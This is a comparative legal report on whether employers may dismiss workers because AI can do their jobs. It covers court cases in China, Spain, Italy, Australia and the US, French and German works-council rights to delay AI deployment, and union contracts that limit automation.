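The European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to work, but the European Court of Human Rights has protected some workers indirectly through the right to respect for private life. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the court held that a Lithuanian law barring two former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs for ten years discriminated against them in their private lives.

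In later dismissal cases, the European Court of Human Rights has considered the effect on a family's material well-being, the distress, and the loss of the ability to practise one's profession, as the European Committee of Social Rights noted in the CFDT decision. A translator who loses her career to AI could suffer all of these harms. But many of these cases involved people whom the state itself had dismissed, such as the Ukrainian judge Oleksandr Volkov. Someone dismissed by a private company would have to show that the state had failed to protect her, and the government could reply that its law already required a valid reason for dismissal and let a court review it.

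Article 15 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects "the right to work under equitable and satisfactory conditions" and equal pay for equal work. The wording suits people who already have jobs, and it does not mention dismissal or unemployment. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights nevertheless found a violation of Article 15 in *Pagnoulle v. Cameroon* (1997) because the government, which was again the employer, had not reinstated a magistrate after his imprisonment.

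### The Council of Europe's position on AI and work

In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It refers to the European Social Charter but does not directly regulate employment, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, a background paper from July 2026. The treaty is also stricter on public authorities than on private companies. The organisation's parliamentary assembly, PACE, made up of national parliamentarians, unanimously backed the draft but regretted that imbalance (Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*).

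PACE's resolutions, which do not bind governments, have gone further than the treaty. In *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020), it called on states to design rules that promote "complementarity between AI applications and human work". A parliament could take this as a reason to favour software that helps claims handlers over software that replaces them, but the resolution specifies no consequences for companies that choose replacement. PACE also asked states to examine a robot tax, study a guaranteed basic income, and oblige employers to set up training, and it encouraged the European Committee of Social Rights to look into AI's effects on labour markets.

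The 2026 background paper is mostly about software that assigns work to employees and monitors them. Its firmest recommendation is that states should require consultation before an employer introduces AI that affects working conditions. This requirement would apply earlier than Article 29, when the employer is deciding whether to deploy the AI, but the employer would still be free to proceed.

In 2026, a PACE committee reached a similar position in a draft resolution based on a report by the French parliamentarian Marietta Karamanli. According to the draft, 27% of workers in the average OECD country are in the occupations most at risk from automation, but technology alone does not determine whether jobs disappear. In the committee's view, a good outcome depends on "responsible decisions by companies", dialogue with workers, and retraining.

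## Can an employer dismiss someone because AI can do the job?

International law calls for a valid reason for dismissal and leaves national judges to decide whether the employer had one. In most countries that protect workers against dismissal, adopting AI can be a valid reason if the employer proves that the job no longer exists, looks for another post for the worker and follows the required procedure. China is the clearest exception, because courts and arbitrators there have held that replacing a worker with AI is not in itself a lawful ground for dismissal. In the United States, an employer usually needs no reason to dismiss someone. Workers have won most of the reported cases, but no judge in those cases ordered an employer to stop using the software.

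### The test for an operational dismissal

An operational dismissal is a dismissal for economic, technical or organisational reasons, as opposed to the worker's conduct or ability. Statutes differ, but a judge who reviews one usually checks four things:

1. The reason is genuine. If an insurer tells its claims handlers that software now does their work, the software has to be doing it when they leave.
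2. The reason explains the loss of this particular post. A system that settles motor claims does not explain why the insurer dismissed someone who handles life insurance.
3. The employer has looked for another post. In some countries this includes worse-paid jobs, or jobs the worker could do after some training.
4. The procedure was fair. The employer gives written reasons and notice, usually pays severance, and in many countries has to talk to the worker or her representatives before deciding.

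The employer normally has to prove most of this. Courts differ most on whether a genuine reason must also be good enough, a question that ILO Convention 158 leaves to national law.

AI makes the second check harder because software seldom takes over a whole job. If it does 70% of a handler's work, somebody still has to do the other 30%. The insurer therefore has to show how much of the work has gone and who will do the rest, and employers have been surprisingly bad at this.

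### China: the employer's own choice

A man the court identified only as Zhou joined an AI company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked large language models' answers to users and filtered out material that was illegal or violated privacy. The company later gave this work to another model and offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it ended his contract.

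An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful. The company went to a district court in August 2025 and lost, then lost again on appeal, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026 in a set of model cases on AI companies and their workers.

The dispute concerned a clause in China's Labour Contract Law. An employer may end a contract with thirty days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if there has been a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind the contract, the change has made the contract impossible to perform, and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The court held that adopting AI was not a major change of this kind, which usually means something like a relocation or a merger. It also held that the company had not shown that the contract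 had become impossible to perform, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer of new terms.

According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, the presiding judge, Shi Guoqiang, explained that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, which was not an "objective" factor like cuts to the business or a need to reduce losses. On this view, a struggling company has a better case for dismissing people than a thriving one, even if both buy the same software.

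Arbitrators in Beijing had reached the same result a few months earlier in the case of a man named Liu, who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. His employer switched entirely to automated collection with AI in early 2024 and dismissed him late that year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that Beijing's guidelines describe a major change as an event that the employer could neither control nor foresee, such as a natural disaster or a change of government policy. The panel found that the switch was a voluntary business decision to stay competitive, and that by dismissing Liu the company had passed the risks of new technology on to him. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou also ruled against an employer that had replaced a graphic designer with image and design programs.

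Relocations and mergers are also business decisions, and a company can foresee its own merger. If they count as objective changes, being voluntary can't disqualify AI adoption. The requirement of impossibility gives the Hangzhou ruling a firmer basis. When a factory moves 800 kilometres away, its workers can no longer do their jobs at the old site. After Zhou's employer installed its new model, there were still answers for him to check and he could still check them, though at a higher cost.

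The reach of the rulings is less clear than the headlines suggested. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports that the court also declared, in a separate statement, that companies cannot unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress. That statement is broader than anything the court needed to decide, and model cases guide other Chinese courts but do not bind them. Article 41 of the same Labour Contract Law, which covers layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, also expressly lists "major technological innovation" among its grounds. The employer must first offer changed contracts, consult the union or the staff, and report its plan to the labour authority. A company may therefore have a lawful ground for replacing fifty workers with AI, even though it has no specific lawful ground for replacing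 one. None of the published cases tested the Article 41 route.

The employer can also retrain the worker, move him to a comparable job at comparable pay, or negotiate a departure that he accepts. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to look closely at whether a company has really done these things.

The company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, and he turned it down. Sixth Tone reported that the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan. This award was most likely on top of the offer, which would bring Zhou's total to about 572,000 yuan. The arbitrators had backed his claim for *additional* compensation, the Australian magazine Information Age described the award as extra, and a company that had offered 311,695 yuan in full settlement would probably not have fought through two courts to avoid paying 260,000. Zhou's salary was 300,000 yuan a year, according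 to Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, so the offer was worth slightly more than a year's pay and the total about 23 months'.

The total does not reliably indicate what another worker would get. Chinese law sets ordinary severance at one month's pay for each year of service and doubles it for an unlawful dismissal. A worker on Zhou's salary with two to three years' service would get at most 150,000 yuan after doubling. Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site, noted that nobody had explained how the company calculated its offer. The court's award also included "related losses" that the reports do not itemise.

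### Spain: the bot in the accounts department

Spanish law accepts operational dismissals for "technical causes", which it defines as changes in the means or instruments of production. If the cause is valid, the worker receives 20 days' pay per year of service, up to a year's pay. If a court rejects the cause, the employer chooses between reinstating the worker with back pay and paying 33 days per year of service, up to two years' pay. For most workers, then, the practical question in a lawsuit is whether they get another 13 days' pay per year of service.

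The best-known case comes from the Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria (2019), a labour court in the Canary Islands. A clerk had worked in the accounts department of the hotel group Lopesan since 2006. In December 2018 Lopesan licensed a program that read payment letters from tour operators, matched them with invoices and sent out reminders. It ran through the night and all weekend. The program followed fixed rules, so it was much simpler than a large language model. In March 2019 the company dismissed the clerk, stating that the program now did 70% of her main tasks.

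Lopesan lost because it could not prove this. When it dismissed the clerk, the program handled 7 of about 500 clients. These were the biggest and probably generated a great deal of work, but nobody had shown how much. In the dismissal letter, Lopesan stated that a reminder took the clerk 15 minutes and the program 55 seconds. Its only evidence for these times was a Deloitte slide presentation without the underlying data, although Lopesan's own accounting system logged how long each task took. The company also cited a gloomy tourism forecast based partly on scheduled flights, but the judge, Javier Ercilla García, pointed out that its biggest clients used charter flights.

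Ercilla could have stopped there. Instead he added what he called a digression, in which he set the right to work against freedom of enterprise. It is a rare judicial attempt to turn the right to work into a limit on automation, and it has roughly four steps:

- Both rights deserve equal protection, so a judge must weigh them in each case, with regard also to the public interest in keeping people employed.
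- The law makes operational dismissal cheap as an exception, to help firms in difficulty. Automation threatens at least 35% of jobs, and a ground that could cover a third of the workforce is no longer an exception.
- A program that replaces a clerk is not a "change" in an instrument of production. A photographer who moves from film to digital still uses a camera. To call the clerk's replacement a change of instrument treats the clerk as an instrument.
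- The program is cheaper largely because it has no maximum working hours, minimum wage or social security contributions. If a lower cost were reason enough, the protections that workers have won would become the reason for dismissing them.

He concluded that an employer which automates only to cut costs cannot use the cheaper form of dismissal.

The last step is the strongest, and it applies even better to today's AI than to a program that reads payment letters. The other steps are weaker. The 35% figure came from estimates of how many jobs were at high risk of automation, but Ercilla treated it as a forecast of how many would disappear. The camera example weakens his argument because, as he acknowledged, digital cameras also eliminated the work of developing film. And most people would call new software that does the accounts a change in the means of production.

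Spanish law had also moved away from Ercilla's view. In 2006 a majority of the Supreme Court accepted that a more efficient use of resources could justify an operational dismissal. Ercilla relied on the dissenting opinion, which required a real need. In 2012 the legislature deleted the word "necessity" from the rule. Ercilla conceded that the legislature meant to make these dismissals easier, but argued that judges must still check whether they are reasonable. Lopesan could appeal to the regional high court. Ercilla's argument binds nobody because it was a digression in a first-instance judgment, and a Spanish lawyer who relies on it has to explain why a court should prefer it to the Supreme Court majority's view.

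Even if every Spanish judge adopted this approach, the effect would be modest, because a company would owe 33 days' pay per year worked instead of the current 20. The court ordered Lopesan to reinstate the clerk or pay her 28,305.49 euros, minus what it had already paid. Either way, Lopesan could keep using the program to match invoices.

Seven years later, a Spanish court considered a dismissal that the employer explicitly attributed to AI. In the Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao's *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026), a draughtsman challenged his dismissal by GHI, which makes industrial furnaces. GHI's letter of 31 October 2025 included several pages on its digital strategy. A new method puts all the measurements and instructions into a three-dimensional model, so engineers need far fewer separate drawings. Three software licences cost 4,725 euros a year, and the draughtsman's salary was 29,871 euros.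 GHI claimed in the letter that the same work would take less than half the time, at a saving of more than 80%.

At the trial in 2026, the evidence undermined GHI's account. A long-serving employee testified that she had received training on the new tool but had never worked with it. The head of mechanical engineering first said that the tool replaced draughtsmen, then that the company had only tested it and afterwards used AI. His report on the AI was dated June 2026, seven months after the dismissal. The most damaging evidence was an internal document from August 2025, which showed that the company was still exploring several AI-assisted design tools and did not want to keep the workers concerned because of their "characteristics and attitudes". GHI dismissed four draughtsmen in all.

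The judge, Teresa Montalbán Gómez, found the dismissal unfair on 6 July 2026. She rejected his further claims, including one for a higher job grade, and gave GHI the usual choice between taking him back and paying him 12,330.56 euros. He had already received 6,452.85 euros, so paying him would cost GHI another 5,877.71. GHI could appeal. She quoted a 2010 regional ruling that a more rational way of organising work is not enough to justify dismissal unless the firm's future depends on it. This is close to Ercilla's view, but the ruling predates the reform and the outcome did not depend on it. AI was a pretext in this case, and existing law already deals with pretexts quite well.

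### Courts that leave the business decision alone

An employer with better evidence can expect to win. The Tribunale di Roma (2025, judgment 9135/2025) upheld the May 2023 dismissal of a graphic designer who had joined a cybersecurity company in March 2022. Her manager testified that as the company shrank, he began using AI tools, which were cheap, fast and good, and took over more and more of her work.

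Italian courts start from the principle that an employer's interest in cutting labour it no longer needs outweighs the worker's interest in keeping the job. The employer must prove that the need is real, that it caused the dismissal, and that there was no other post for the worker. This company showed that its investors had gone, that its landlord was evicting it for unpaid rent, that many employees had left, and that it had begun a formal crisis procedure. It had decided to concentrate on two software products, and the remaining posts required programming or cyber intelligence skills that the dismissed worker did not have.

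Italian newspapers treated the case as the first lawful dismissal by AI. Fabrizio Di Modica (2026) argues in *AI e legittimità del licenziamento* that they misread it. He thinks AI was only a support tool in a company that was cutting costs anyway, and that the dismissal would have been unlawful if AI had been an independent cause. His reading of the facts is persuasive, since a company that couldn't pay its rent would probably have let a junior designer go in any case. His legal claim is doubtful, because Italy's highest court held in 2016 (judgment 25201) that an employer can dismiss someone for operational reasons without being in financial difficulty, and that greater efficiency or higher profit can be enough. A healthy Italian company that had really replaced its designer with software and had no other post for her would have a fair chance of winning.

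German courts defer to employers even more openly. Under the Protection Against Dismissal Act, "urgent operational requirements" can justify a dismissal, and the Federal Labour Court largely leaves the business decision behind them to the employer. Judges review whether that decision was obviously unreasonable or arbitrary, not whether it was wise or the savings were large enough. If the insurer decides that software will handle its claims from 1 July, a German judge will generally accept that.

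The insurer must then show the judge that it carried out the decision and that the need for this handler's work really disappeared. If the decision amounts to little more than cutting a post, the insurer must explain in some detail who will do the remaining work without excessive overtime. It must choose between comparable employees by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, so it can't simply keep the youngest or cheapest handlers. If it has a works council, it must hear the council before each dismissal. GHI would very likely have lost in Germany as well, since it had barely carried out the plan it relied on.

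### The search for another post

If courts will not question an employer's decision to automate, the worker's best protection is the employer's duty to look for another post for her. How much this protects her depends on whether the employer must also train her for that post. Italian law requires the employer to consider lower-ranking jobs that suit her existing skills, but not to teach her a new occupation.

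In *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente* (2026), Aldo Andrea Presutto accepts that the Rome judge applied the law correctly but argues that the law is out of date. He reads the case differently from Di Modica, arguing that the designer's work had not disappeared and that AI had let one person do the work of two. A designer has the visual judgement needed to direct an image generator and check its output, so she may be the best person to operate it. Presutto would therefore require the employer to find out, before dismissing her, whether reasonable training would make her useful again. He would not let judges question the choice to automate, which the Italian constitution protects as private enterprise. But he warns that if courts look no further than that choice, an employer could justify any dismissal by pointing to new software.

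The proposal is attractive for small changes. It would do less for the insurer's claims department, because even if all 200 handlers learned to supervise the software, the insurer might need only ten supervisors. The German statute already has a similar rule. It treats a dismissal as unjustified if the worker could stay on after reasonable retraining and agrees to it, but only if the employer has a vacant post, and the employer does not have to create one. Presutto's longer article, *L'automazione intelligente come giustificato motivo oggettivo*, compares the Italian criteria with French and German law.

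In Australia, the duty can achieve a lot even without a training requirement. The Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, upheld an unfair dismissal claim by a contracts administrator who earned 155,000 dollars a year at LVL80, a Sydney supplier of tower cranes, according to Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026). The company began recruiting a senior lawyer in September 2025. Less than three months later, it told the administrator that his position was redundant, partly because AI could do some of his work. The meeting lasted half an hour at most, and his employment ended the same day. He had asked about one of three vacant posts, at much lower pay, but the company considered him unsuitable.

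The worker argued that colleagues were still doing his work and that no program could negotiate contracts with clients. Commissioner Sarah McKinnon gave little weight to the first point, since redundancies commonly involve sharing out someone's duties. Under Australian law, a redundancy is not genuine if the employer skipped a required consultation or could reasonably have found the worker another post. The company lost on both grounds, because it had decided before it spoke to him and he could have moved to a vacant job as a sales and operations administrator. He received just under 18,000 dollars, a third of it as a pension contribution.

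LVL80 could have avoided this dispute by giving the employee a few weeks' notice, talking to him honestly and offering him the vacant job. The ruling did not address how much of his work the company could hand to AI.

### The cost of losing

In each of these cases the court judged the dismissal decision and left the deployment decision to the employer. Even reinstatement would not have changed that, because Lopesan could have taken its clerk back and kept the program. The rulings therefore constrain AI mainly through the price they put on a badly justified dismissal. Converted into months of the worker's pay, that price varies a great deal:

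| Case | What the worker was to receive | Months of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Hangzhou | about 572,000 yuan, if the award came on top of the offer | 23 |
| Accounts clerk, Las Palmas | 28,305 euros, if not reinstated | 16 |
| Draughtsman, Bilbao | 12,331 euros, if not reinstated | 5 |
| Contracts administrator, Sydney | just under 18,000 dollars | 1.4 |
| Graphic designer, Rome | nothing from the lawsuit | 0 |

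Length of service explains part of the spread. The Las Palmas clerk had worked for nearly thirteen years and the Bilbao draughtsman for less than five. The Spanish totals also include the severance the employers had already paid.

For an employer deciding whether to automate, the relevant figure is how much more it would pay if it lost in court than if the dismissal were valid. In Bilbao the difference was 5,877.71 euros. By GHI's own figures, the software saved about 25,000 euros a year on the draughtsman's post, so if it had worked as the letter promised, the company would have recovered the difference in less than three months. Lopesan put the annual cost of its program at 12,900 euros and the cost of the clerk at 28,412. By the statutory formula, the judgment cost Lopesan roughly 13,600 euros more than a valid dismissal would have, which is less than a year's saving. The program had also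 taken over some of the work of two colleagues.

Legal fees, delay and bad publicity add to these sums and may be significant for a small company. But everywhere except China, a company whose software works can avoid most of the extra cost by keeping good records, waiting until the system is running, and looking properly for another post for the employee. The rulings probably do more to delay dismissals until the AI is ready than to prevent them.

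China differs because good records would not have helped Zhou's employer. It could have proved that its model checked answers perfectly and still have lost. Even so, the law requires only that the employer offer a decent alternative job or a negotiated payment, and it can keep using the model either way.

### Employment at will and layoff notice

Most American workers lack even this protection. Under employment at will, either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law specifically forbids the reason. Forbidden reasons include race, disability and retaliation for reporting certain violations, but not replacement by AI. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal, after a probationary period, though many union contracts also require it. Without such a requirement, workers like Zhou or the Las Palmas clerk would have no claim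 about the automation itself. The workers who sued Meta over its layoffs had to argue that AI tools had discriminated in selecting them.

The main duty on the employer is to give notice of large layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 applies to companies with at least 100 employees. They must give 60 days' written notice before closing a site if 50 or more people there will lose their jobs. They must also give notice before laying off at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of its workforce. A company that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

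For the insurer, whose handlers cost 50,000 a year each, the penalty would be about 8,200 per handler. Replacing a handler with software that costs 10,000 a year would save that much in two and a half months. The insurer could avoid the duty by dismissing fewer than 50 people at a time, although the act adds together layoffs within 90 days unless the employer shows they had separate causes. New Jersey goes further than federal law. Since 2023 it has required 90 days' notice and a week's severance pay for each year of service in mass layoffs, whatever the reason.

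The federal notice does not normally have to explain why the layoffs are happening, so it provides little information about AI's role. In 2025 New York began asking employers on its layoff form whether automation or other technological innovation had contributed, and Connecticut has taken up its own disclosure requirement for mass layoffs. Such questions could give legislators better figures on how many jobs AI replaces, if employers answer frankly, but they do not give workers grounds to contest a dismissal.

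## Can workers' representatives delay or block an AI system?

Since February 2025, French judges have suspended AI tools at several companies because the employers had not properly consulted their works councils first. These orders restrict deployment itself, unlike the dismissal rulings in China, Spain and Australia, which left the software running. But a French council can only delay a tool, usually by a few months. A German council can hold up some systems until the employer agrees terms with it or a conciliation board decides. Outright limits on automation come mostly from union contracts, in industries where strikes cost employers a great deal.

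### How a French council gets a tool suspended

French companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult their works council on the subjects listed in Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code, including "the introduction of new technologies" and any measure likely to affect the size or structure of the workforce. Two neighbouring articles require the employer to consult the council before making a decision, and to give it enough time, precise written information and a reasoned reply to its comments.

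Sandra Mitterrand, a Paris judge, explained in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) that an employer must consult workers' representatives before management commits itself firmly enough to affect how the company runs, even if it has not settled the details. Each stage of a multi-stage project needs its own consultation. The insurer with 200 claims handlers would therefore have to consult before deciding in principle to automate claims, much earlier than ILO Convention 158 requires.

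If the insurer skips this step, the council can ask a judge for an emergency order. It has to show a "manifestly unlawful disturbance", meaning an obvious breach of a legal rule. It does not have to show that the software works badly or that anyone will lose a job. The judge can order the employer to open a consultation, suspend the tool until the consultation ends, and set a daily penalty, payable to the council, if the employer disobeys.

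The consultation ends when the council gives its opinion or runs out of time. It normally has one month, or two if it appoints an expert, mostly at the employer's expense. Silence doesn't help the council, because the law then treats it as consulted. In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), on nine layoffs at the online media company Konbini, the judges held that the council's month had run out even though a dispute about its expert was still before a court. (In a consultation on technology the clock does stop while the employer challenges the expert, so an employer that objects may lengthen its own delay.)

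The employer can then go ahead even if the council objected, because the opinion is not binding, as the law firm Ogletree points out.

An insurer that follows the rules therefore loses about two months. If the software could replace all 200 handlers at once and save 40,000 a year on each, the delay would cost the insurer roughly 1.3 million. If it ignored a suspension order instead, it would save about 22,000 a day while paying a penalty of 1,000 a day. The penalties French judges have set would not deter a large employer by themselves, but a judge can impose a higher one, and obstructing a works council is a criminal offence.

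### The French orders so far

The first order, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), ruled against the insurer MetLife. The company told its council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications, but refused repeated requests for a consultation. The council sued in June, and management opened a consultation in September. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the council went back to court in November because the company had put the tools into use without waiting for the council's opinion.

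MetLife replied that it was only testing them. But everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, and the whole communications department had trained on Synthesia, a video generator. On 14 February 2025 the judge held that this "pilot phase" was a first implementation, and suspended the tools until the consultation closed. By then the consultation had been open for nearly five months, while MetLife would have needed only two if it had waited. The company also had to pay the council 5,000 euros in damages and faced a penalty of 1,000 euros a day for each breach. Ogletree reports that the penalty could run for 90 days, while Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) reports 900.

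An employer can still run a real trial without consulting the council. According to Semaine sociale Lamy, both this judge and a Paris judge in January 2024 distinguished such trials from phased rollouts. If a company is comparing products with a few employees and has not decided whether to buy, it is still preparing a project. If it has already decided to install a system in steps, it needs the council's opinion before it starts.

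The order from Créteil on 15 July 2025 suspended a trade publisher's AI tools until the end of the consultation but let the company's working groups on AI continue. The tools improved the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the order was the first in which a French judge expressly treated AI as a new technology under Article L. 2312-8. *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by the journalists' union SNJ, identifies the employers as Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, two subsidiaries of Infopro Digital.

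SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the staff representatives' account of what followed, is the fullest record of how long such a suspension lasts. Management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one named Digi, and not until late August. The consultation began in late September. Experts spent two months on it and found that staff lacked information and training, and both councils gave unfavourable opinions. By 9 December, when the tools had been off for a little over three months, the company had announced that they were coming back. The councils obtained a training plan, but management refused them a charter on AI and regular consultations during the roll-out.

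On 4 May 2026, management announced that it would cut the posts of all 19 permanent sub-editors at the two companies, who check, correct and lay out articles. Five new editors would instead work with AI across 26 titles. In SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026), the representatives complained that the company had argued for months that AI was not a new technology, and now cited "technological change" as its reason for the layoffs. The two subsidiaries had an operating margin of 27% in 2024, before interest, tax and depreciation, but French law lets profitable companies justify layoffs by technological change. The councils' victory had protected the sub-editors for less than ten months, though the layoffs still need a further consultation.

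Mitterrand assessed two tools at the broadcaster France Télévisions. The first, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to generative AI and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and the company wanted to open it to everyone. Mitterrand ordered a consultation and suspended deployment until it was complete, with a penalty of 1,500 euros a day for up to six months. The second, Raiponse, a chatbot that answers questions about pay and leave, had moved to a large language model. It stayed in use because the council had already given an opinion on the first version and could not show that the new one would affect anyone's work differently.

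An employer can have to consult workers' representatives about an upgrade to an AI system if it will use the new version differently. The software company CS Group replaced a program in which staff recorded their skills with Cornerstone Skills and Napta. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge, Virginie Polo, accepted that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did not do substantially more. But only two business units had used the old program, while the new ones would cover all 2,241 employees and feed into annual appraisals. Polo suspended them until the end of the consultation, with a penalty of 500 euros a day for up to 90 days. CS Group had already paused deployment while it waited for the ruling, so the delay exceeded two months before the consultation started. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* calls some of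 the reasoning in this line of orders legally debatable, because a company can now owe a consultation on "new technologies" without introducing a new technology.

On 10 February 2026, a Paris court ruled against a works council in a dispute over Microsoft's Copilot 365, a general-purpose assistant that a company had offered to volunteers for four months. The court held that the trial was at too early a stage to require consultation, that the tool had no clear effect on particular tasks or jobs, and that higher productivity was not in itself a risk to health. The trial was not delayed, and the council also lost its expert.

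The council argued that Copilot was a major change to working conditions and did not rely on the separate ground of new technology. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* doubts that relying on that ground would have changed the result, since the feared job losses were hypothetical. Under Mitterrand's looser test, which requires only that a technology be likely to affect workers, the council might have done better once the trial was over.

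The highest court to rule so far has sided with the councils. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal suspended a specialist media company's use of ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant until consultation with its works council ended, according to the law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees have already used AI on their own initiative. The firm does not name the company or say how long the suspension lasted.

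Unions now use the duty to consult as leverage. On 30 September 2026 a managers' union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, filed a formal "social alarm" over AI that it said management had deployed without consulting. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reported that management had five working days to meet the union. Staff elections were due three weeks later, which may explain some of the urgency.

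### Germany: agreement on monitoring, money for job losses

In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software keeps a log of who did what, so most of it needs agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Until then, the council can ask a court to stop the employer from using the system.

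The board decides which data the system may record and who may see it, not whether the company should automate the work. A tool that helps claims handlers will usually fall under section 87, because it records how fast each handler works. Section 87 is the council's strongest right, but it gives the council the least power where software replaces people completely, because a system that settles claims without handlers has nobody to monitor.

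The right also does not always cover tools that employees access on their own. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to bar a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The staff used it in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they typed or otherwise monitor them.

Since 2021, section 90 has expressly required employers to inform and consult the council in good time when they plan to use artificial intelligence in working procedures. The council can call in an expert, and under the same reform it no longer has to prove that it needs one to assess AI. But section 90 only requires a discussion, much as French law does, and the fine for withholding information is at most 10,000 euros.

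Sections 111 and 112 deal with major operational changes in companies with more than 20 employees. Large staff cuts count as one, and so does the introduction of "fundamentally new" working methods. The insurer would have to negotiate two agreements with its council:

- A *reconciliation of interests* settles whether, when and how the change happens. The employer must seriously try to reach one, including before the conciliation board, but nobody can force it to sign. If it goes ahead without trying, it owes compensation to the workers it dismisses. Regional courts disagree on whether they can also halt the dismissals in the meantime.
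- A *social plan* compensates workers for what they lose, mainly through severance pay. Here the conciliation board can impose terms on the employer, though it must take account of what the company can afford.

Social plans often pay half a month's salary or more for each year of service. A handler on 50,000 a year with ten years' service would receive about 21,000 at the half-month rate, and the insurer would recover that from its savings in just over six months. Negotiating the plan can take months, and an employer in a hurry may well pay more to finish sooner.

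### The United States: bargaining over the decision or its effects

American employees have no European-style works councils, so their power to delay or block an AI system depends on having a union, and only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to one. Where there is a union, federal law requires the employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. It is disputed whether that duty covers a decision to automate.

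*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) is the leading case. The company cleaned a nursing home in Brooklyn and ended the contract after a dispute over its fee. It dismissed its 35 workers there, soon after they had elected a union, and refused to bargain. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by seven votes to two, holding that an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations and collective bargaining "outweighs the burden placed on the conduct of the business". A decision to close part of a business for purely economic reasons did not pass this test. The employer still had to bargain over the *effects* of the decision, such as severance pay, and early enough for the bargaining to be meaningful.

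The majority expressly gave no view on automation, leaving such cases to be judged on their particular facts. A union could cite *Fibreboard*, a 1964 case in which the Supreme Court required bargaining because the employer had simply given its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor. The insurer's case looks closer to *Fibreboard*. The insurer would still be settling claims, it would have replaced its staff to save on labour costs, and a union could offer concessions on those costs. The insurer would reply that investing in a new system is central to how it runs its business, and courts have usually been sympathetic to that argument.

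Even if the union won, the insurer would only have to bargain until the talks reached a deadlock, and could then bring in the system on the terms of its last offer. Many contracts also contain a management rights clause in which the union has already given up its say over new technology.

### Limits that unions win by contract

A union can negotiate a contract that gives it power to delay or block a system even where the law does not. The clearest example is the contract between the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, and their employers. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers may use semi-automated equipment but must agree with the union on staffing and job protections.

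The union had unusual bargaining power because its members handle about half of the country's container trade, and the cargo cannot easily go elsewhere. In October 2024 they struck for the first time since 1977, and returned to work after three days with a promised pay rise of about 62% over six years. The employers settled the automation terms in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed and after President-elect Trump had publicly sided with the union. Insurance clerks could not stop imports by striking, and their employer could probably move claims processing abroad.

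Hollywood's writers won limits on AI after striking for 148 days in 2023, for part of that time alongside the actors. Under the three-year contract that ended the strike, a studio could not treat AI output as "literary material", the category of writing that earns credit and pay, so it could not use a machine's draft to reduce a writer's credit or fee. It also could not require a writer to use AI, and it had to disclose any AI-generated material it gave to writers. The contract did not stop studios from commissioning fewer scripts. Clauses that did not mention AI protected jobs more directly by setting a minimum number of writers for most television series, for example five for a season of seven to twelve episodes.

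In South Korea, Hyundai Motor announced in January 2026 that it would put Atlas, a humanoid robot, to work in its factories from 2028. Its union replied that "not a single robot" would enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. The union pointed out that a robot can work around the clock and needs little more than maintenance once bought, while three shifts of workers need three salaries.

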